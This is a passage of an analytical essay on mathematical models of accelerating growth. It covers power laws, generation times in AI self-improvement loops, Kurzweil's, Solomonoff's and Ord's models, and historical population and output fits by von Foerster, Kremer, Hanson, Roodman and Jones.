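The double exponential given by dA/dt = 0.05A(1 + log A) starts at 5 percent a year, like the curves in the table, but it is finite at every date. At year 10 it has reached 1.91, while the curve with p = 2 has reached 2.00. It would take good data to tell the two apart, even though the p = 2 curve goes to infinity only ten years later. By year 100 the double exponential has reached about 10^64, and the curve with p = 1.1 has reached 1,024. The p = 1.1 curve goes to infinity in year 200, but it stays below the double exponential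 until the last instant before then. Whether a curve reaches infinity at a definite date is therefore a poor guide to how fast technology grows in the meantime.

Moravec found that squaring the factor (1 + log A) is enough to make growth reach infinity at a definite date again. He also found an endless series of functions in between, made by multiplying in the logarithm of the logarithm, then the logarithm of that, and so on. Each grows faster than the last, but none reaches infinity at a definite date. Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case because p would have to equal exactly 1, and these functions look like even more special cases. Ord thinks they are less far-fetched when A and log A come from separate causes. For instance, A might be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as that number grows.

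Blow-up also requires f(A) to be positive at every level from A0 upwards, which can create a critical level. Suppose a technology decays by 4 percent a year without upkeep, so that dA/dt = 0.05A² − 0.04A. Below a level of 0.8, decay exceeds growth and the technology shrinks. A technology that starts at 1 is above that level and goes to infinity in year 40, compared with year 20 without decay. Sandberg describes a model of cities with this structure, in which larger cities produce more per head but must spend part of what they produce on maintenance.

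Resistance removes the singularity for every starting level only if it catches up with the feedback as A rises. Resistance that grows more slowly than the feedback, as in the example of upkeep, delays the date and creates a level that technology has to pass before it can reach infinity. A contributor to a collection of comments on Vinge's Singularity therefore overstated the case in arguing that, because nothing works perfectly, "a simple resistive term" removes any singularity.

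### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), the best-known forecast of super-exponential growth, has no such critical level and no date at which growth becomes infinite. It describes two positive feedbacks. An evolutionary process, in which Kurzweil includes technology, uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so its progress speeds up. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which makes the exponential growth rate itself grow exponentially. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but by then another has taken over. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth method to sustain the growth of computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

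"The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), puts this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a given sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, because better knowledge makes better computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help people find more knowledge. Together, these assumptions make dW/dt proportional to W, so W grows exponentially. He then adds the resources spent on computing, N, which grow exponentially, and makes dW/dt proportional to N times V. The percentage growth rate of W is then proportional to N, so W grows as a double exponential.

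In these equations the feedback has been strong enough to sustain growth from the start, and Kurzweil extends the law back to the origin of life. He wrote that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite. He expected progress to look like a break only from the perspective of unenhanced people, because it will at some point become too fast for them to follow. The law therefore doesn't imply that a critical threshold lies ahead.

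Sandberg points out that in Kurzweil's equations, spending on computing, N, grows on a fixed schedule regardless of W, although Kurzweil's law says that people spend more on computing because it has become more cost-effective. If N depends on W even weakly, say as W^0.1, then dW/dt is proportional to W^1.1, and W reaches infinity at a definite date. Sandberg says that any positive feedback from W to N would have this effect. This is slightly overstated, since N could rise with the logarithm of W, which would again give a double exponential.

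Kurzweil chose the logarithm in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Moravec had supplied equations for Vinge's 1993 essay, which contained none, and several of them went to infinity. Kurzweil replied that an exponent above 1 is hard to justify in theory. He preferred a rate of W log W and gave the example of a network. If the number of people on the internet doubles, it serves twice as many people, which accounts for the factor W. Its value to each of them also rises, but far less than twofold, and he thought a logarithm described this well. Kurzweil thought the engineer Bob Metcalfe had overstated the effect by proposing that a network's value grows as the square of the number of users. If the growth rate of knowledge followed Metcalfe's rule, p would be 2 and knowledge would reach infinity at a definite date, whereas at Kurzweil's rate it would remain finite at every date.

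His other argument was that a finite world cannot hold infinite knowledge. This is true, but it is an equally strong objection to his own curve, which also exceeds every finite limit, only later. The argument from networks is more relevant, but it concerns a network's value to its users, and it is unclear why research productivity should follow the same rule.

### Computers that speed up computing

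Kurzweil's opponents needed a mechanism that could push the exponent above 1, and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already proposed one. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that machines as capable as human computer scientists join the effort to make computing cheaper. Let C be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with C = 1 for the people alone, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

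dC/dt = Rx and d(log x)/dt = aC.

According to the first equation, spending at a rate R adds machines to the community, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing gets cheaper in proportion to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a to 0.1733, so that the original community on its own would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dC/dt = a(C² − 1)/2 + R.

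For large C, this is a power law with an exponent of 2.

Solomonoff found that C goes to infinity for any positive R. He defined R = 1 as spending that would buy, in one year at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. In his example, 10,000 machines cost $100 million at the start and the project spends $10 million a year, so R is 0.1. He calculated that C reaches infinity after 4.62 years when R is 1, 11.11 years when R is 0.1, and 21.51 years when R is 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the time less than fivefold.

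Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to occur. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. In his equations, though, C reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity. By then the price of computing would have to be halving about every two weeks. He regarded the continued fall in price as the critical assumption, because past falls had required radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

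In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people do the research unaided, they add to knowledge at a steady rate, so computer speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then their speed reaches infinity at a definite date.

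Sandberg reports another version in which people and computers work side by side. Suppose that people alone would double computer speed every two years. Nine years before the singularity, computers are only about 5 percent faster than they would have been on that trend. Two years before it, computers do half the research. Nobody could detect the coming singularity in the data available nine years ahead, although a single equation governs the whole history.

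Moravec thought he had greatly overstated the effect of knowledge in these models, so he tried weaker assumptions. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity, but if speed rises as the square of knowledge, growth again reaches infinity at a definite date.

### Generation time

Better methods take time to reach the machines that use them. Differential equations omit this delay, so in them a gain in A raises the growth rate at once. Ord compares the real process to a microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners hardly notice such short steps, but when AI systems help to build their successors, each step may take months or years.

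If technology improves in yearly steps, its level stays finite at every date. With c = 0.05 and p = 2 again, but with 0.05A² added once a year, the level is 9.6 at year 20, when the smooth curve is infinite. It reaches about 217,000 in year 26 and more than 2 billion in year 27, but it is still finite. Ord points out that this holds for any function f, however fast it grows. Only finitely many steps come before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The result also holds if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

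A singularity therefore requires a generation time that shrinks towards zero. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next one. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, so infinitely many occur within 4 years.

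Ord turns the observation into a theorem. Suppose successive turns of the loop have generation times T1, T2, T3 and so on, and each turn adds some gain to A. Then A goes to infinity at a definite date if and only if the sum of the generation times is finite and the sum of the gains is infinite. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns are completed before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains add up to a finite number, A never exceeds a fixed ceiling. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains an infinite one, infinitely many turns take place before a certain date, and together they raise A above every finite level.

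Extra strength on one condition cannot make up for failure on the other, as two of Ord's examples show.

In the first, turn number n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth turn, which ends after just over two years, produces a number with 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. Any finite period therefore holds only a finite number of turns, some 270 million in the first twenty years.

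In the second example, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, only slightly less than in the first, and adds 1/n to A. The turns take about 100.6 years in total, and their gains add up to infinity, so A has a singularity at the end of that time. One year before the singularity, A has risen by only about 460.

The condition on gains is closely related to the loop gain k. If k is constant, the gains add up to infinity when k is at least 1 and to a finite total otherwise. But a k above 1 does not shorten the generation time, so it cannot produce a singularity by itself, as in Fermi's pile.

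Generation time, the time each turn of the loop takes, is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a technology goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in successive years, the doubling time falls from a year to half a year, then a quarter and an eighth. The doubling time approaches zero, but the generation time stays at one year, so there is no singularity. A falling doubling time shows that growth is super-exponential, but only the generation time can show whether growth may reach infinity.

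Ord concludes that growth which is super-exponential but always finite should be treated as the normal case. In models that use differential equations, it occurs only in a narrow range between the exponential and the power laws, but when growth happens in steps of fixed length, all super-exponential growth stays finite.

### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops in AI development differ in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the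 slower ones advance too.

Suppose each turn of the loop improves A by 10 percent, the first turn takes a year, and each later turn takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Without a floor on the length of a turn, infinitely many turns would fit into ten years, and A would reach infinity at year 10. If no turn can take less than a month, the process reaches that floor after 24 turns, a little over nine years from the start, when A has grown about tenfold. A then grows at a steady exponential rate, slightly more than tripling each year, and is about 23 times its starting level at year 10.

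Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have phases of this kind. At first, people do all the research and progress is exponential at a human pace. AI systems then take over more of the work, generation times fall, and growth is super-exponential for a while. As generation times approach their floor, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The second exponential phase depends on each turn improving A by a constant percentage. If each turn added only a constant amount, growth would be linear once generation times reached their floor.

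The ceiling could be far below the best possible mind. Ord lists several limits that could stop progress earlier, including those of silicon chips, of neural networks as a method, and of the available training data. One explosion might stop at a much lower level than another, although some discussions assume that an explosion ends at or near perfect rationality.

A process without a singularity can still be dangerous. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Ord warns that people would have far less time to study the risks of each system before the next arrived.

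### Infinite measures and finite records

Some measures of ability could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One is the average number of tasks a system completes before it makes a mistake. This average is 100 at 99 percent reliability, 1,000 at 99.9 percent, and infinite at 100 percent, though the system has merely stopped making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first mathematical description had a singularity that physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

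Ord puts the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in roughly the same class. The time horizon is the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which an AI system's success rate falls to a set level. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Even with unlimited computing efficiency, a system might remain weak where there is no clean way to check its answers, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. Ord adds that measures of duration are also unlikely to be linked to a rapidly falling generation time.

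The choice of scale matters less for singularities than it did for Chalmers's proportional gains. Super-exponential growth on one scale may be ordinary growth on another, but if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too. If neither of two measures can rise without limit unless the other does, a singularity in one is also a singularity in the other. Reliability and the number of tasks between mistakes do not meet this condition, because the number of tasks can rise without limit but reliability cannot exceed 100 percent.

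Ord shows that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and faster growth over a later stretch can make up for slow growth over an earlier one. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. A forecaster who assumes a power law would conclude that p exceeds 1 and calculate a date for the singularity. But if the growth rate continues to rise by 10 percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and remains finite at every date.

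Ord still treats a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it, but he considers this evidence limited, especially near 1, where small errors reverse the forecast. He would add information about how the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall, and he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. These seem more useful to measure than the exponent, because the practical question is how far growth rates will rise before something stops them, and the lower limit on generation time is one thing that could.

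Kurzweil's figures for computing speed can fit either a double exponential or a power law that reaches infinity, depending on how the last figure is dated. From 49 calculators and computers, he estimated that the speed a given sum buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year at the time he was writing. The first two figures can be dated to the middle of their periods, 1930 and 1958. If the third describes 2001, the doubling time fell by about 1.5 percent a year throughout, as it does in a double exponential. If the third is instead an average for the years since 1966, it belongs in the early 1980s. The doubling time then fell in almost a straight line, by about a year every 25 years, as it does in a power law with p at about 1.05, and that curve would have reached infinity around 2010.

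## Past accelerations in population and output

Estimates of world population go back much further than data on computing, and the population growth rate rose for most of that time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, collected 24 published estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They found an equation that fitted the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent.

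Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded, because their members compete for food. The three engineers supposed that people do the reverse. People can communicate and so form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition copes better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, N, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. This is the power law with a growth exponent of about 2, and it makes population infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the choice of a Friday the thirteenth was a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really expect people to fill the universe.

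### How the formula failed

The actual figures below are from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) up to 1990, and from rounded United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
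| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula required. A list of follow-ups on the website of Stuart Umpleby includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Population was ahead even in 1994, halfway to the date, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

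The growth rate had started falling much earlier. Population grew by 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 percent in the 1970s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s, while the formula gave 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 percent. Growth fell behind the formula during the 1970s, but population had grown faster than the formula in earlier decades, so it stayed above the curve for another twenty years. *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the curve with the data, dates the divergence to about 2000. In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

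### More people, more ideas, more food

The 1960 equation contains a feedback but says little about how it works. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism in four steps.

1. Farmers produce food from land, labour and technology. The amount of land is fixed, so if technology stays the same, a larger population has less food per person.
2. Population grows when income per person is above some steady level and shrinks when it is below. This is Thomas Malthus's assumption, and it means that technology determines how many people the land supports. If landowners receive a third of output, technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people.
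3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. A new plough costs no more to invent for a million farmers than for a thousand, and all of them can copy it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.
4. Since population follows technology, the growth rate of population is also proportional to population.

The second step has some independent support. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries before 1500 and found that those with better technology and land had denser populations but not measurably higher incomes.

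Kremer tested the conclusion on 37 periods from one million B.C. to 1990. He found that annual population growth, in percent, was about 0.52 times the population in billions, with a constant near zero. If technology improved independently of population, the size of a population would not help to predict its later growth. For 1500, when the population was 425 million, the equation predicts growth of 0.22 percent a year, and the estimated rate was 0.25 percent. For 1900 it predicts 0.85 percent, and the estimated rate was 0.83 percent. Starting from the population of 1960, the equation predicts an infinite population in 2023, within the margin of error of the doomsday date.

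Kremer also considered whether bad data could have produced the result. Random errors would weaken it. If historians put the population of some year too low, growth after that year looks too fast, so low populations seem to grow quickly. His main source, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's atlas of population history, did not assume smooth acceleration either. As far as he could tell, McEvedy and Jones pictured population rising after each great invention and then levelling off.

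The model fits less well over shorter periods. Without a correction for the periods' unequal lengths, the relationship is not statistically significant in the centuries of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, when population fell for reasons the model doesn't include.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

A correlation over time cannot rule out some other cause that grew over the same period. Kremer therefore looked for populations that could not share inventions. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 B.C., rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, and contact almost ceased until about 1500. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

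To get numerical estimates, Kremer chose the one unknown constant in his equation so that the equation gave the Old World's actual population density in 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

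Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunters with boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmania had neither of those weapons. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and five regions one time in 120.

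The odds of 1 in 120 are correct only if every order would be equally likely when population has no effect on invention. But a large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect. The model's population density for the Americas is also about a sixth of the historical estimate. The test still supports the feedback, but less strongly than those odds would.

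Tasmania is the most interesting case for a critical threshold, because its people, who numbered between about 1,200 and 5,000, lost some of their technology, including how to make bone tools. Skills die out if too few people practise and teach them. In a footnote, Kremer observed that a model with such losses would have more than one possible outcome, including extinction. In such a model, the population at which people invent techniques as fast as they forget them is a critical level, like the one that upkeep creates in a power law. Kremer thought it mattered little for the world as a whole, and no known figures place it more exactly.

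### Falling birth rates

*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its neglect of finite resources. But population growth slowed while people were becoming richer and better fed, which fits Kremer's explanation better.

His simple model assumes that population adjusts to technology at once, but people can have children only so fast. When technology improved by a few hundredths of a percent a year, births easily kept pace and incomes stayed low. As the feedback made technology grow faster, population fell behind and income per person rose. Parents with more income had more surviving children when incomes were low, but fewer at higher incomes, because their time was worth more and they spent more on each child's education. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures cited in *On the probability distribution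 of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020).

The loop had run from people to ideas to food and back to people. People still produced ideas, but better technology no longer led to more people. In a more general version of his model, Kremer let the rate of invention depend on both population and existing technology, A, and estimated that it was proportional to population to the power 6/5 times A to the power 2/5. While population follows technology, 1 percent more technology means about 3 percent more people, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(3 × 6/5) times A^(2/5), or A^4. If population is constant, dA/dt is proportional to A^(2/5). The growth exponent thus drops from 4 to 0.4, from far above its critical value of 1 to well below it, even though invention still depends on population and technology in the same way.

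The estimates of 6/5 and 2/5 are rough, since Kremer derived them by assuming that technology grows at 2 percent a year and population at 1 percent in the modern economy. The drop does not depend much on the exact values. In any model where each discovery makes the next somewhat harder, a constant growth rate requires a growing research force. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses this point to explain why growth in the richest countries has not sped up since about 1880. In the same models, growth accelerates again if more output produces more researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise treats low fertility as a limit on growth that machines able to replace human labour might remove.

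According to Sandberg, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has suggested another interpretation of the slowdown: humanity has moved from having many children to investing more in each, so growth now depends more on the quality of people's work than on their number. If so, part of the old feedback loop still operates through education, which is also central to one of the main theories of the Industrial Revolution.

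### Growth in steps

Kremer's curve accelerates smoothly from the first stone tools to 1960. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) described the same history as three periods of steady growth with quick changes between them. World output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and about every 900 years under farming. In his preferred fit, it doubles about every six years under industry. Each period's growth was more than a hundred times as fast as the previous one's. The growth rate stays the same within a period, so nothing in the record of farming would have shown that industry was coming. Hanson also used the pattern to forecast another, faster period of growth.

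His equation is a sum of exponential terms. Suppose a farming economy starts at a thousandth of the size of the hunting economy around it and doubles every 900 years. After 4,500 years it is still only 3 percent as large, and total output has hardly changed. After 9,000 years it has overtaken hunting, and total output then grows at farming's growth rate. Roodman points out that on this view the dynamics behind every later revolution were already present two million years ago but were too small to notice. Growth visibly speeds up when farming takes over, even though no feedback loop has passed a critical strength.

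Hanson's fit also allowed the modes to interact. Farming largely replaced hunting, which made the first change sharp, while industry worked alongside farming, which made the second more gradual. The six-year doubling time for industry is doubtful, because the fitted curve is heading towards it but the world economy has not reached it. Hanson (1998) gave the present doubling time as 15 years in an earlier mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and in Roodman's data world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. With a doubling time of 15 years, industry grows about 60 times as fast as farming. Two transitions are also very few from which to infer a rule about the size of the next.

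### Theories with a true threshold

Some economists have built models in which the mechanism of growth itself produces the break. In Oded Galor and David Weil's "unified growth theory" of 2000, parents choose between having more children and educating them better, and schooling is worthwhile only when technology changes quickly enough. In a small population, inventions are rare, parents don't invest in schooling, and a small burst of progress leads only to more people. The growing population gradually speeds up invention, as in Kremer's model. Once the population reaches a critical size, this slow state is no longer possible. Parents begin to educate their children, educated people invent more, and faster change makes education more valuable still. The economy then moves to rapid growth, and families become smaller.

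This theory has a true critical threshold. Feedback between education and technology has no effect until technological progress reaches a certain rate, and then becomes dominant. Smooth population growth can bring the economy to that rate, so the theory includes Kremer's feedback for the early period and adds a second feedback loop for the later one.

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 model has a threshold but no feedback from the economy to technology. Firms can use a production method that requires land or one that needs only labour and capital, and both methods improve at fixed rates. Firms adopt the second method only once it has improved enough to cover its costs at current wages and interest rates, after which the shortage of land no longer holds incomes down. The model therefore produces millennia of stagnation followed by an industrial revolution. This means that a sudden break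 in the historical record is not enough to show that feedback passed a critical strength.

Kremer objected that theories which divide history into stagnation and growth rarely predict when an economy will move from one to the other. He also objected that they treat the ages that produced the wheel, the plough and Euclid's geometry as stagnant. This second objection applies less to Galor and Weil, whose slow state includes steady invention. In Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), technology and population likewise rise for thousands of years while living standards stay nearly flat, and then consumption per person climbs steeply in less than two centuries.

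A long plateau can also end in a steep rise without any change in the underlying process. Roger Koppl, Abigail Devereaux, Jim Herriot and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed a model of this in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018). In the model, people make new goods by combining or modifying old ones, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of goods. Koppl and his colleagues argued that this process has been the same for at least 200,000 years and was bound to produce a very long plateau and then a steep rise.

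A simplified version uses only pairs of tools. Suppose a society begins with 100 kinds of tool, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance each year of leading to a new one. There are 4,950 pairs, so a new tool appears about every 200 years.

| Year | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 200 |
| 18,000 | 1,000 |
| 19,000 | 2,000 |
| 19,800 | 10,000 |

The average path is a power law with an exponent of 2, and it reaches infinity in year 20,000. If people also combine three or more tools at a time, the plateau is flatter and the rise is steeper.

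This example assumes that people examine every pair every year, and by year 19,800 there are about 50 million pairs. If people could examine only a fixed number each year, and the pairs remained equally promising, new tools would arrive at a constant rate and growth would be linear. A large supply of possible inventions therefore makes growth explosive only if the effort to search through them also grows. In Kremer's model, population supplies this effort, so the combinatorial account does not replace his.

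### Roodman's estimate

The economist David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much of an acceleration the record of output implies once one allows for chance. In his model, the growth rate of world output, Y, is roughly

sY^B + δ + a random shock,

where s and B set the strength of the feedback and δ is mostly a loss through depreciation. The shocks matter because they persist. A plague that delays an invention leaves the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly afterwards. Earlier statistical fits had added an error to each observation separately and ignored this effect.

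Using data from 10,000 B.C. to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which makes the growth exponent 1.55. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output became infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated histories, with a standard error of eight years. The probability that it would never become infinite was about one in 10^69, assuming that the equation is correct.

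The model fits the last two centuries poorly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was progressively higher in the predicted range, and since 1960 it has been progressively lower. If the shocks were independent from one period to the next, long runs like these would be rare. When Roodman ended the data in 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, and adding nineteen more years of observations moved it to 2047. With population in place of output, the median date was 2175. With output per person, the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 B.C.

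Roodman argues that constant growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth, because growth models in which every input depends on output produce a constant rate only if the modeller assumes one. He does not conclude that the acceleration is over. American income per person has risen by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, while the country's population growth fell from 2.9 to 0.7 percent. His argument does not explain how higher output would again lead to more people, as it did before fertility fell.

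He takes the infinities mainly as a sign of instability. In one of his simulations, two economies start with stocks of technology and capital that differ by only 0.3 percent, but the richer one takes off around 1800 while the poorer one decays. In another, growth uses up natural resources, and output shoots up and then collapses to zero. An equation that fits past acceleration can therefore produce a crash if it includes something that growth destroys.

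### What the ancient figures can bear

All these models depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. The published population series agree fairly well, but Roodman notes that this is partly because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. One widely used estimate of half a million people in deep prehistory appears to contain an arithmetic error, because the area and density used to calculate it multiply to 9.65 million. Hanson preferred this estimate to an older one.

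Estimates of past output are even less certain than those of population. Bradford De Long estimated output over the past million years by extrapolating a relation between population growth and income that he observed mainly between 1850 and the Second World War. Roodman rejected this method for earlier times, but he too filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose along with population. The early output figures are therefore largely derived from the population figures, so a curve that fits both has not passed two independent tests. A text on the Equitable Growth website presents De Long's series with a warning that agreement between estimates does not make them correct.

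Whether population growth appears to have accelerated between 10,000 B.C. and 1500 can depend on the estimate for the year 1 A.D. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 B.C., 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 percent after it. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times as large, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, which means growth slowed. Roodman uses an uncertainty range of 75 percent either way for that year.

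An older series by the ecologist Edward Deevey differs even more, with 86.5 million people in 4000 B.C. compared with McEvedy and Jones's 7 million. In Deevey's figures, population grew by 0.07 percent a year in the four millennia before that date and by only 0.01 percent a year in the four millennia after it. This looks much more like a step than a smooth curve. Kremer still found a strong relationship between population and growth in Deevey's data, but the large modern values dominate that regression and would hide a step in prehistory.

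Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures affect his forecast by raising or lowering them all together, with larger changes to older figures. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this test shifts the whole curve in one direction, so it cannot detect an error at a single date, which could turn acceleration into steps. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had built his own statistical model of the record doubted that "fancy math" gives more insight than verbal debate when the data are this bad.

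The broad rise in growth rates holds up despite uncertainty in the early population estimates. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 B.C., by about 0.04 percent over the next ten millennia, and by 1.3 percent between 1900 and 1990. Doubling the estimate for 10,000 B.C. would lower the second rate by less than a fifth. The separation of the continents gives some independent reason to think the rise is connected to the number of people inventing things. Neither kind of evidence is precise enough to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in two or three steps. The clearest and best-documented change in the strength of the feedback is that it weakened when richer parents began to have fewer children.

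## Returns to research and the critical value

Since births stopped rising with output, better technology has no longer brought more researchers automatically, so models of modern growth treat the two separately. The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, as before, L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each of them is.

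The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much the flow of new ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas a year. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time on coordination, so economists usually put λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by only 41 percent.

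The difficulty parameter, β, describes how fast improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of δL^λ/A^β, so each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 2^β if the staff stays the same. If β is 1, researchers add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If β is above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks.

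With a fixed number of researchers, this is the earlier power law with a growth exponent of 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential for any β above zero. Suppose 1,000 researchers begin by improving a technology by 5 percent a year from a level of 100. If β is 1, they add 5 points every year, so the level reaches 200 after 20 years, when growth is 2.5 percent a year. If β is 3, growth has fallen to about 0.6 percent a year by the time the level reaches 200.

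To keep the growth rate constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. Technology then grows r = λ/β times as fast as the research staff, where r is the returns ratio. According to Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), population growth accounts for only about a fifth of American growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from more education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people in research. None of these can rise forever, so Jones thinks growth could slow markedly.

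### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether β is above zero. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. This ratio would stay constant if ideas were not getting harder to find and λ were 1. It fell sharply in almost every case they examined.

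Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but each doubling took more research than the last. By the end, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

These figures give a rough estimate of β. Density doubled about twenty times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. If λ is 1, β is about 4.2/20, or 0.2, which matches the value Jones gives. He reports much higher values for other technologies. The last two columns below are calculated from β.

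| Technology | β, if λ is 1 | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Returns ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 5 |
| US economy as a whole | 3 | 8 times | 0.33 |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times | about 0.15 |

Research productivity fell in every row, but r is far above 1 in the first and far below it in the others. Chips improved so much that the eighteenfold increase is not evidence of poor returns. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the research, makes this point using 25 doublings of density and a 25-fold rise in researchers. Chips became about 32 million times as dense, so unsurprisingly the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers. On those figures r is about 5.4.

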